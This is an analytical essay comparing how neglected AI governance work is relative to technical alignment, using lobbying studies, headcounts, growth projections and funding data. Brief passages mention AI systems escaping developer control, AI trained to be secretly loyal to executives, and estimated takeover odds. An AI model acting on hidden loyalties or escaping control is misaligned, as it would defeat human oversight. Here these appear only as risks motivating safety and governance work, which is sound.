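Political scientists have generally found that spending only weakly predicts policy outcomes. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and whether it got what it wanted. On most issues, policy had not changed after four years. One reason for the weak connection was that rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, so a company's money could help a small charity's cause. Another was that existing policy already reflected past influence, which favoured whoever wanted to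 keep it.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of how campaign contributions affect votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

Money can have a larger effect than weak correlations suggest. Organisations spend most when they expect to lose, which hides some of the benefit, and studies of votes miss bills that lobbyists kept off the agenda. Money also helps people gain access to officials. In a field experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the supporters were donors.

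A small change to the contest model allows for weaker effects. Raise each side's spending to a power m, where a lower m means that money matters less:

chance of winning = Sᵐ/(Sᵐ + Oᵐ)

marginal value of S = m × P(1 − P)/S

The first table assumed that m was 1. If m is 0.2, a side with $10 million still has a 28% chance of winning against opponents with $1 billion, and another million adds 0.41 percentage points. Against opponents who also have $10 million, another million adds 0.50 points, so the size of the opposition makes little difference to the value of a donation. Compared with the first table, an extra million adds much less in an even contest (0.50 points instead of 2.5) but about four times as much in the most lopsided one.

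Nobody has estimated m for AI policy, and it probably varies. Money may matter more for an obscure amendment that few voters are watching than for a law that has been in the news for months. New York's RAISE Act fits that pattern. Legislators passed it despite millions of dollars of opposition, but it lost much of its content in later negotiations with the governor.

### Small groups with public support

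If money has only a weak effect, a small group might win with public support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money" was against regulation while public opinion favoured it. His claim about money was wrong for elections, since Curi had reported the $48 million of pro-regulation election spending a week earlier. It is closer to the truth for lobbying, although Anthropic is again an exception.

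Public support improves a group's chances, but its effect on the value of another dollar depends on how support and spending interact. For example, a group might spend $1 million against opponents who spend $20 million, with m again equal to 1.

| Effect of public support | Chance of winning | Gain from another $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.45 points |
| Does the work of $50 million | 72% | 0.04 points |
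| Makes the group's money ten times as effective | 33% | 2.2 points |

In the second row, public opinion achieves most of what the group would have paid for, so catastrophic-risk governance is less neglected. In the third row, a letter from the group has more influence because the legislator knows that voters agree with it, so a small budget achieves more.

For data centres themselves, the votes look more like the second row, since local opposition won almost everywhere. For catastrophic risk, the third row seems more plausible. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Voters with those concerns may welcome a law against dangerous AI models, but they are unlikely to ask for mandatory testing or know what a good test would include. A new Congress could respond to them with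 a construction moratorium and do nothing about loss of control, unless someone who cares about that risk proposes a clause on it.

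## Which kinds of catastrophic-risk governance work are scarcest?

By McAleese's figures, governance has about a sixth fewer people than technical safety, but the differences within governance are much larger. In the United States in 2025, more than three times as many people studied AI policy as promoted it to politicians, and some specialties had only a few dozen people. Which job someone takes within governance may therefore matter more than whether they choose governance or alignment.

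### Three researchers for every advocate

The three-to-one estimate comes from Jason Green-Lowe's seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, compiled the figures from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He classed anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. This gave 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

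The count leaves out government employees, who aren't supposed to lobby, and professors with no tie to a policy institute. It also leaves out technical researchers, most students, organisations that mainly recruit or raise money, and anyone who wants AI companies left entirely alone. Green-Lowe did not publish the names, because some of the organisations try to keep a low profile, but the posts give enough figures to test several of the choices behind the count.

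| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's own staff of ten as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's staff of 22 as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Credit researchers with some advocacy of their own | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |

The bottom row assumes that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective per hour as a professional. None of these changes brings the two groups close to equal.

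A bigger weakness of Green-Lowe's count is that it relies on job titles. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a London institute, describes staff researchers whose work reached decision-makers without going through an advocate. One was a vice-chair who helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, and others advised AI companies on their safety policies. The count would classify someone doing the same work in Washington only as a researcher.

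### The case for reversing the ratio

Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. In this view, the central problem is that AI developers gain from releasing risky systems early, and only governments can change that. Research helps mainly by making advocates more persuasive, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. Similarly, a construction crew of 1,000 can spare a surveyor, but a crew of two needs both people building.

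Green-Lowe sorts governance work by its distance from passing and enforcing laws, which is level 0. Persuading officials to do so is level 1, drafting bills is level 2, commenting on proposals is level 3, and general theory about AI risk is level 4. Much of the field's research is at levels 3 and 4, but Green-Lowe would like most people to work at level 1 and perhaps 10 or 20% to draft bills.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the relative usefulness of the two kinds of work. Suppose progress is proportional to Rᵃ × Aᵇ, where R is now the number of researchers, A is the number of advocates, and a and b measure how much a 1% increase in each group helps. Then

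value of an extra advocate ÷ value of an extra researcher = (b/a) × (R/A)

If 1% more research achieves as much as 1% more advocacy, an extra advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher. That ratio is far larger than the 1.2 between alignment and governance. The present split is right only if 1% more research achieves 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocacy. That might have been true when nobody knew what to ask for. Green-Lowe accepts that a new field needs abstract research, but thinks AI governance has already done enough of it.

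In the comments, one reader pointed out that the American vice-president had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligent AI. The reader said that most of the effort behind it went into research, and that good research also wins over respected scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who can influence more people than a large number of advocates can. Green-Lowe replied that the main report already worked as advocacy, because it told a vivid story with a good and a bad ending and put the supporting research on separate pages. Another reader thought people were overestimating its success, because an official who has read a report may not change any policy, and wanted the team behind it to spend less time on new research and more time meeting policymakers.

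The exchange makes the researcher-to-advocate ratio harder to interpret, since *AI 2027* required both research and persuasion. But it offers little support for papers that nobody presents to an official.

Evidence from GovAI also suggests that would-be researchers are not the scarcest people. The institute received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places on its three-month fellowships, which were mainly for research. For 2026 it planned a new track for people experienced in communications, advocacy, fundraising and operations, citing the field's "urgent demand for non-research focused talent". Many applicants may have been unsuitable, but a research institute has little reason to exaggerate the need for other kinds of staff.

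### How the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, drafted model laws and persuaded three offices to change bills. Unusually, it openly asked for strict legislation against catastrophic risk, including licences for advanced AI. Its effect on policy is hard to judge, partly because much of its work was building relationships, and it closed before it could use them.

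A former employee at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, and later came to think that few rejected it entirely but many held it to too high a standard. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee also gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs, and disagreements about its direction contributed to the departure of two founding members.

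The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders reject advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once, and Coefficient Giving had funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger group. The former employee's estimate of total spending is more informative. By that estimate, direct advocacy receives about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. That share is a rough guess, with a range of 1 to 15%, because many grants are private.

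American tax law explains some of the shortage. Donors can't deduct gifts to groups that lobby without limit, and many foundations can't make such gifts at all, so advocacy would probably receive less money than research even if every grantmaker valued them equally. Supporters of AI regulation have since spent far more than $20 million on elections, but campaign advertisements don't replace people who visit congressional offices.

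### Political will

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) extends Green-Lowe's argument beyond the United States. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The essay argues that governments and companies already know of useful safety measures but aren't applying them, because most of the 100 to 1,000 key policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

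The essay ranks policymakers on a four-step scale. Those at Level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, and those at Level 1 are themselves convinced of it. At Level 2 they push for action, and at Level 3 they are champions who keep pushing even when it harms or isolates them. In mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, which the essay treats as Level 0 or 1. It counts roughly three champions, citing Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed mandatory testing of advanced models, and Senator Sanders.

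According to the essay, the number of members discussing these subjects has doubled about every 5.5 months. But growth from a "handful" in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026 implies a doubling time of roughly a year, so the faster rate may describe only part of the period. The count also predates the November elections and doesn't measure what politicians think in private. One reader proposed an eight-step scale that separates private from public concern, because a politician can be convinced long before saying so.

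Other figures in the essay come from the author's own experience. Fewer than five AI safety organisations spend any of their time on the United Nations, and maybe five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. An outsider can't easily check either number. The author also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader who used a language model to look for the idea instead of the word found 108 submissions, or 7%, that raised loss of control. After rereading some of them, the author conceded that the search had been too narrow, but found only about nine that discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

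The essay also says that persuading an official takes many conversations, ideally with independent people, and that funders wrongly treat a second group approaching the same institution as redundant. If so, returns to advocacy increase at first, because the first meeting with an official may achieve almost nothing while the fourth may change their mind. The usual rule that extra effort is worth most where there is least of it would then fail in places with almost no advocacy. One counterexample is Canada, where a single ControlAI employee brought together a cross-party group of members of parliament and triggered hearings on superintelligence.

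### Are the policies ready?

Advocates also need policies to propose, and some people think these have yet to be designed. Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can make things worse, for example by encouraging people to start new AI companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries that hasty laws will lock in a bad approach. GovAI's director writes that decision-makers often lack "a full picture of the policy options" and their trade-offs.

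CeSIA's head replied that several policies are ready, including incident reporting, outside evaluations and screening orders for synthetic DNA. One reader doubted that existing safety practices would be enough. Another pointed out that models which keep learning after release could make current tests, and any law that depends on those tests, obsolete. The reply was that governments should require the tests anyway, because the tests would also show when existing methods were failing.

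Green-Lowe's own complaint partly supports the other side. One of the seven posts lists "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail or promoted. For example, researchers have proposed that governments monitor large computing clusters, but a legislator can't introduce a research paper as a bill. Both sides could therefore agree that the field lacks people who turn ideas into legal text.

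Which work is scarcest also depends on the policy. Governments could require DNA screening with little further research, so politics is the main obstacle. An international limit on AI training needs inspection methods that engineers are still testing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies try no harder than today, and 19% under a strong international agreement. He estimates that a nearly ideal version of the agreement would halve the 19%. These are one researcher's guesses, and an earlier version gave 7% instead of 19%. But they suggest that how well the agreement is designed matters a good deal, even if political will reduces the risk most.

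### Judging a small niche

According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens. But dividing any field finely enough makes it look neglected. Suppose governance has 500 people and an analyst splits it into 20 equal specialisms. Each has only 25 people but also only a twentieth of the field's importance, so an extra person there is worth no more than before the split.

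With logarithmic returns, an extra person is worth more in a niche than in the field on average only if the niche's share of the field's importance times tractability exceeds its share of the field's people. A niche with 40 of a field's 500 people would need a share above 8%. The test is uncertain for groups this small, because each added person may still contribute more than the last.

### Verifying international agreements

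Two rival governments might both prefer to slow AI development but refuse because each expects the other to cheat. Verification would let them check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what an inspector might need to confirm: that a data centre is running models but not training them, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. The inspector would have to do this without seeing trade secrets or customers' data.

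In one design, the data centre's owner declares what its computers are doing. Devices outside the chips record some of the network traffic, and a secure cluster of computers checks the declaration, so neither government has to trust the other's chips.

Cankaya (2026), in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people met in Berkeley in spring 2026 to plan this work. Cankaya calls the field "still tiny" and short of both talent and money. Forty is only a rough guide to the field's size, because some attendees had other jobs and some researchers weren't there. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system, and Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the field's growth.

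Lack of political demand may explain why so few people do this work. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, compared arms-control treaties and found that political conditions explained the strength of their verification better than the danger of the weapons did. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had some of the strictest checks because both sides wanted them and could carry them out. People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether a working verification system would change leaders' minds about AI.

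Verification technology may also need less new science than its small workforce suggests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. That makes the work look more tractable but leaves less for additional inventors to do. Engineers who build and attack prototypes would still be useful, and anyone counting the workforce might well list them under technical safety even though their work supports a treaty.

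### Working with Chinese institutions

A treaty on advanced AI would probably need China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Preparing for such an agreement means arranging meetings between scientists and officials, comparing safety standards, and finding out which inspections each side could accept.

There is no reliable count of the people doing this work. Participants at the Berkeley workshop thought that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially nobody working on verification for treaties. They were judging from outside, and Chinese officials or military researchers might study the subject without publishing. Chinese AI companies say little about catastrophic risk, but the participants couldn't tell whether that reflected the companies' views or caution about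 speaking in public. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, though, warned in January 2025 about disorderly competition between countries over AI.

Most newcomers couldn't fill this gap, and an enthusiastic foreigner without good contacts could do harm. The work takes language skills, contacts and the trust of people who may face political risks for talking to foreigners, so a well-connected Chinese specialist could be extremely valuable. Verification adds a security problem, because details that help Chinese engineers build a shared system might also help someone defeat it. The workshop's participants were unsure when or how to involve Chinese researchers.

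### State legislatures

State campaigners draft bills, find sponsors and defend the text through amendments. The Secure AI Project focuses on this work and helped with the laws in California and New York. Encode does it alongside federal campaigning. There is no separate count of state campaigners, but Green-Lowe counted 56 American advocates in total, including people working on Congress and federal agencies. Even if all 56 had worked on state laws, there would have been only about one per state.

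However, some states matter more than others. California has most of the leading AI companies, and a law there can affect how they behave elsewhere. New York copied most of California's text, so a second state may need much less drafting than the first. Congress might also override state laws, which would waste some of the work on them unless the federal law kept their main requirements. CAIP concentrated on Congress partly because it thought only federal law was powerful and durable enough to control companies with billions of dollars. The small number of state specialists may therefore be reasonable, although two successful laws suggest that a few good specialists can achieve a lot.

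### Emergency planning

An emergency planner would work out in advance what a government should do if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control. Officials would need to know who can order a company to stop running a model, whom to call at the company, and which technical experts to trust. Some of this requires new legal powers, which is why CAIP's model law included emergency powers.

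CeSIA's head saw the organization struggle for lack of preparation when Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI-assisted hacking. CeSIA tried to use the moment to explain other risks, but it was too slow and made mistakes, and many policymakers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The essay concludes that advocates need their analysis and contacts ready before a crisis, because the right response to an alarming event may not be obvious.

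The essay doesn't estimate how many people do this planning, and a public list could miss most of them because governments keep some emergency plans secret. Officials also have reasons to put it off, since they get little credit for preparing for something that may never happen, and a plan written for today's models could be out of date when it is needed. Emergency powers are dangerous because a leader could use them to take control of AI companies for personal advantage.

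### Extreme concentration of power

Another niche is preventing a small group from using AI to gain almost unchecked power, a danger Hadshar (2025) describes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A company's leaders might train military systems to be secretly loyal to them, or a government might replace so many workers with AI that it no longer needed its citizens' cooperation. People working on this search models for hidden loyalties, design contracts that limit what governments and AI companies can do together, and seek better protection for whistleblowers.

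Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on extreme concentration of power at a handful of organisations, and even fewer working on it full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Courts, legislatures and campaign groups already resist less extreme concentrations of power, and some of their work should help here. Searching AI systems for hidden loyalties is also alignment research, so this is another niche that spans the two fields.

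The profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and a law that restrains company executives could strengthen government officials who want power for themselves. Researchers also don't yet know which interventions would help most. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving nevertheless hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, and offered to help pay for career changes. The grantmaker expected the first 50 people to struggle because so much of the problem was still undefined.

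## How does the comparison change as more people and money arrive?

A headcount measures current effort in a field, but alignment and catastrophic-risk governance are both growing, and most of the work on them may lie ahead. The field with fewer people now can still receive more total work by the time its problem has to be solved, as an earlier example with invented figures showed.

At the growth rates McAleese gives, governance will overtake technical safety in 2028, and over five years the two will receive about the same amount of work. But the rate for governance is poorly supported, and much of the money and attention now arriving is meant for other problems with AI.

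### Early work and later entrants

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when a year of work on a distant danger does the most good. People understand a danger better as it gets closer, so they can aim direct work more accurately if they wait. But setting a field's direction and recruiting people to it do more good the earlier they happen. Ord's considerations mostly favour setting direction and recruiting now, and leaving direct work until later.

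Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds some reasons to do direct work soon. Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only those already in the field can work on one that arrives next year. To see how much this matters, Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for AI that comes soon (within 20 years) with work for AI that comes later (in 20 to 70 years):

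value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here S means soon and L means later, p is the probability of facing each case, and n measures how well people can aim work at it today. The last term, r, is the total work the case will have received by the time it matters. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed values for the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians, work on the soon case would be about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case.

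That formula assumes a newcomer has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, that each field grows in proportion to the work already in it, so someone who adds 1% to the total today will still have added 1% at the deadline. The formula then becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work done so far. With a median guess of 3 for the second ratio, soon work is worth 0.66 times as much as later work. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is between the two assumptions, and that using another researcher's guesses could reverse the conclusion.

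Each assumption fits some work in AI safety. A lawyer who drafts a reporting clause in 2026 that someone else would have drafted in 2027 makes it available a year earlier, which may be worth little if no legislature is ready for it. But New York took most of its frontier AI law from California's, so the people who worked on California's text also shaped New York's. Early work shapes later work in technical research too. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four training programmes and treats each one as a bet by its mentor. If that is right, today's senior researchers are choosing which skills the next few hundred researchers will learn.

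### Projecting the two headcounts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts annual growth at 21% for people in technical safety and about 30% for people in governance. Starting from 600 and 500, the headcounts after t years are 600 × 1.21ᵗ and 500 × 1.30ᵗ. They are equal when

t = ln(600/500) ÷ ln(1.30/1.21) ≈ 2.5 years

The count dates from September 2025, so governance would become the larger field in spring 2028. Over five years, technical safety would total about 5,000 person-years of work and governance about 5,200, so today's gap of a sixth disappears in these totals.

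The 30% annual growth rate for governance is the weak point. McAleese found that a straight line fits the governance data well, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate. The 30% figure matches compound growth from 10 people in 2010 to 489 in 2025. Those 10 are Google DeepMind's current governance staff, whom the method counts from 2010 because DeepMind opened that year. If DeepMind had one such person in 2010, the same calculation would give 51% a year.

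Growth since 2022 is probably a better guide. Sorted by founding year, the tables show technical safety growing from 386 people to 604, or 16% a year, and governance from 294 to 489, or 18.5% a year. These figures include new organisations and some closures but omit growth within organisations. A reader of the post thought governance was growing more slowly than technical safety even in the last three years, which is true of the number of people added (about 65 a year against 73) but not of the percentage.

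| Growth over the next five years | Technical: people, person-years | Governance: people, person-years | Technical work ÷ governance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% and 30% a year | 1,560, 5,000 | 1,860, 5,200 | 0.97 |
| 16% and 18.5% a year, as since 2022 | 1,270, 4,500 | 1,170, 3,900 | 1.13 |
| 21% a year, and 65 more governance people a year | 1,560, 5,000 | 825, 3,300 | 1.51 |

At the growth rates since 2022, governance would take about nine years to catch up with technical safety. If governance grows linearly while technical safety grows exponentially, governance will fall further behind. The straight line that best fits governance's growth since 2010 rises even more slowly, by about 33 people a year. A gap of a sixth is therefore too small to rely on, and we can't predict from this projection which field will be larger in 2030.

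A headcount also leaves out AI agents, which can take over experiments more easily than meetings with legislators. The effort going into alignment may therefore grow faster than the number of people working on it.

### An uncertain deadline

How much future growth matters depends on how long the field has. Work already done counts too, at least for problems that need one lasting solution. Adding up McAleese's tables year by year since 2010 gives about 3,300 person-years of past work in technical safety and 2,900 in governance. Both figures are probably too high because of how the tables treat young organisations. The next table adds them to the projection at 21% and 30%, and assumes the two problems are equally important and tractable.

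| Deadline | Technical total | Governance total | Extra person-year in governance, relative to technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,000 | 3,400 | 1.16 |
| 5 years | 8,300 | 8,000 | 1.04 |
| 10 years | 21,300 | 27,200 | 0.78 |

When the deadline is uncertain, the quantity to average is 1/r, as Cotton-Barratt points out, because the value of an extra person-year varies with 1/r. If all three deadlines are equally likely, this makes governance more neglected by 8%. Averaging the totals instead gives 11,200 person-years for technical safety and 12,900 for governance, which makes alignment look more neglected by 15%. The one-year deadline has the most influence on the average of 1/r, because an extra person-year matters most when little other work gets done.

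If early work attracts a proportional amount of later work, the comparison depends only on past totals, not on the deadline. An extra person-year is then worth about 15% more in governance than in alignment. So even if governance grows faster, expected growth makes alignment the more neglected field only for someone fairly confident that the deadline is more than about five years away.

### Where the new money is going

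The largest possible source of new money is the wealth of people at AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. A few days later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts at about $144 billion. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

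Little of this money can be donated yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Donors can also put money in donor-advised funds, which give them the tax benefit immediately but have no deadline for paying charities.

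If the $144 billion reaches charities over ten years, and even 1% of it goes to reducing catastrophic risk from AI, the field would gain $144 million a year. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated all AI safety spending at $800 million a year. If a tenth of the new money went to direct advocacy, advocacy's budget would rise by 72%, from $20 million to $34 million, while spending on everything else would rise by 17%. How donors divide the money could therefore change the comparison more than how much they give.

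Many other causes are competing for this money. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing to approach Anthropic's staff. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker, to $1 billion. The funding already announced by companies and funders gives some idea of their priorities.

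| Giver and recipient | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, labour-market programme | $200 million | Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs |
| Anthropic, Claude Corps | $150 million | Placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI |
| Anthropic, San Francisco Foundation | $50 million | Local charities |
| OpenAI Foundation, 163 nonprofits | $50 million | Community services, arts and local journalism |
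| Anthropic, Public First Action | $40 million | Advocacy for AI safeguards |
| Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research | $36 million | Technical safety research |
| Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million | Helping countries other than the US and China make AI safer |

The fourth row comes from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the Redwood grant from Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and the last row from Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The bottom three rows, which bear most directly on catastrophic risk, make up 16% of the total. On average, Anthropic's gifts in the table put five times as much money into jobs as into safeguards. The table covers only a handful of announcements and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, but it gives reason not to treat money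 from AI companies as money for AI safety.

Within that 16%, governance gets slightly more than technical research, mostly because of one gift. At $200,000 per person-year, the $10 million from Astralis and Macroscopic would pay for about 50 person-years, a tenth of the governance field's annual work. Some of the other new technical money comes in small amounts or in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. These credits help with experiments but don't pay salaries.

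It is hard to predict whether AI company staff will favour alignment research or governance. They know technical research best, and a donor whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price may hesitate to fund a campaign to halt its products. The OpenAI Foundation, whose money also comes from an AI company, describes its AI resilience programme as support for technical solutions. But *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations matched Anthropic's side rather than their own leadership's, so some staff are evidently willing to fund regulation that their employers' leaders oppose.

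### People, governments and voters

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. That is as many people as McAleese counted in technical safety and governance together. Few signatories will change jobs, but if 5% of them went to work full time on verifying international agreements, that would be 55 people, more than came to the Berkeley workshop on the subject in spring 2026. The letter asks for a policy, but the tools it mentions would need engineers, so a headcount could classify the same recruits under either technical safety or governance.

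Three government institutes, in Britain, the European Union and the United States, account for 85 of the 195 people added in governance between 2022 and 2025. The British institute also accounts for 50 of the 218 added in technical safety. Without the three institutes, governance would have grown by about 37 people a year instead of 65. Ministers and legislators set them up during one burst of political interest in 2023 and 2024, and unless another follows, the straight-line projection may be too high.

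Another could follow soon. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim expects a strong bill on frontier AI soon after.

But people who tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction may not vote on it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Committee staff hired to deliver on those promises will be working on AI policy, but not on catastrophic risk. If the new attention brings 1,000 people into AI policy and 5% of them work on catastrophic risk, the specialist field grows by 50 people, or a tenth, but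 anyone measuring it by searching LinkedIn for "AI policy" would think it had tripled.

Training programmes are aimed much more directly at the problem, and they have no shortage of applicants. GovAI received 18,000 applications for about 80 places, which suggests that the number of places limits the inflow, rather than a lack of interest. *Project Tailwind*, from the funder Coefficient Giving, is looking for people to found new AI safety initiatives, on the grounds that nobody has taken responsibility for some of the most important problems. A founder can add more to a field than one more applicant, because a new organisation creates jobs.

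### Outflows and reversals

Growth rates calculated from a list of organisations mostly miss departures. McAleese's technical table has a column for the year an organisation closed, but the governance table doesn't. The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 with a staff of about ten, appears in neither table, so its closure didn't affect the governance figures.

People also cross from one field to the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up most of its research for public advocacy, so it appears in the technical table as a group of 10 that closed in 2024 and in the governance table as a group of five that opened the same year. Joe Carlsmith went roughly the opposite way. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).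 McAleese lists the funder under governance and Anthropic's safety teams under technical work, so one career move can widen the gap between the fields by two people without changing the total across both.

Funding can shrink faster than the workforce. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, began making grants for AI safety in early 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November. Anyone who had left a job because of a grant then had to compete with more applicants for less money.

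The present wave has a similar weakness. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan reports that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's established funders are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash would hit old and new donors together.

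It might also make their money less necessary. One of Chen's commenters suggested that funding would be worth much less if AI stalled, presumably because the danger would be further off. In that case, I × k falls along with R, and a field can lose half its money without an extra dollar becoming more valuable. A crash would probably hurt alignment more than governance, because AI companies and start-ups employ more of the technical researchers, and civil servants' jobs don't depend on share prices.

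Governments can undo past governance work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how the Trump administration cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU moved to weaken its AI Act. Some governance work therefore has to be done again, whereas a research result keeps its value after a change of government. This puts the useful total of past governance work below 2,900 person-years and makes the field somewhat more neglected than the tables imply.

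### Allies and opponents

Public attention brings in opponents as well as allies. Transformer links the launch of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, to AI becoming a charged political subject. In the contest model used earlier, new opponents make an additional safety advocate less valuable if the safety side was already losing, but more valuable if it was winning easily.

Attention could also change what the allies want. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer, expects other concerns to take over a popular movement against AI risk and leave it backing proposals that can't work. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that passionate newcomers who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the specialists, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example. If they are right, a large inflow could leave the specialists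 with more work correcting their own side.

Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, thinks specialists underestimate the public. Rogers argues that an unpopular campaign can help, and gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactics, but home insulation became a prominent issue and more moderate groups won policy changes. Rogers accepts that violence can discredit a whole movement and that people have reason to worry about polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, wants to keep AI from splitting the parties as climate change did.

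Climate campaigners had one measurable goal, to slow and reverse warming. Rogers doubts that the various groups worried about AI could agree on an equivalent. Without one, most newcomers would probably work on whichever concern drew them to AI. The number of people working on catastrophic risk would still rise, but far more slowly than the number working on AI.

### Signs that a field is no longer neglected

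Under logarithmic returns, there is no particular size at which a field stops being neglected. It stops being an especially good choice for another person once they would do as much good elsewhere. The best evidence would be how easily organisations replace people who leave. If an organisation that loses a good researcher or lobbyist can find an equally good one within weeks, and the replacement was not already doing similar work, the person who left was adding little.

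In alignment, another sign would be several groups publishing the same result within a few months, particularly on subjects such as scheming and control, where the survey of the main conferences found only 43 papers in seven and a half years. So would grantmakers reporting that the best proposal they rejected this year was much weaker than the best one they rejected three years ago. More safety papers would not be enough evidence, since most of the growth could be in work that companies need for their products.

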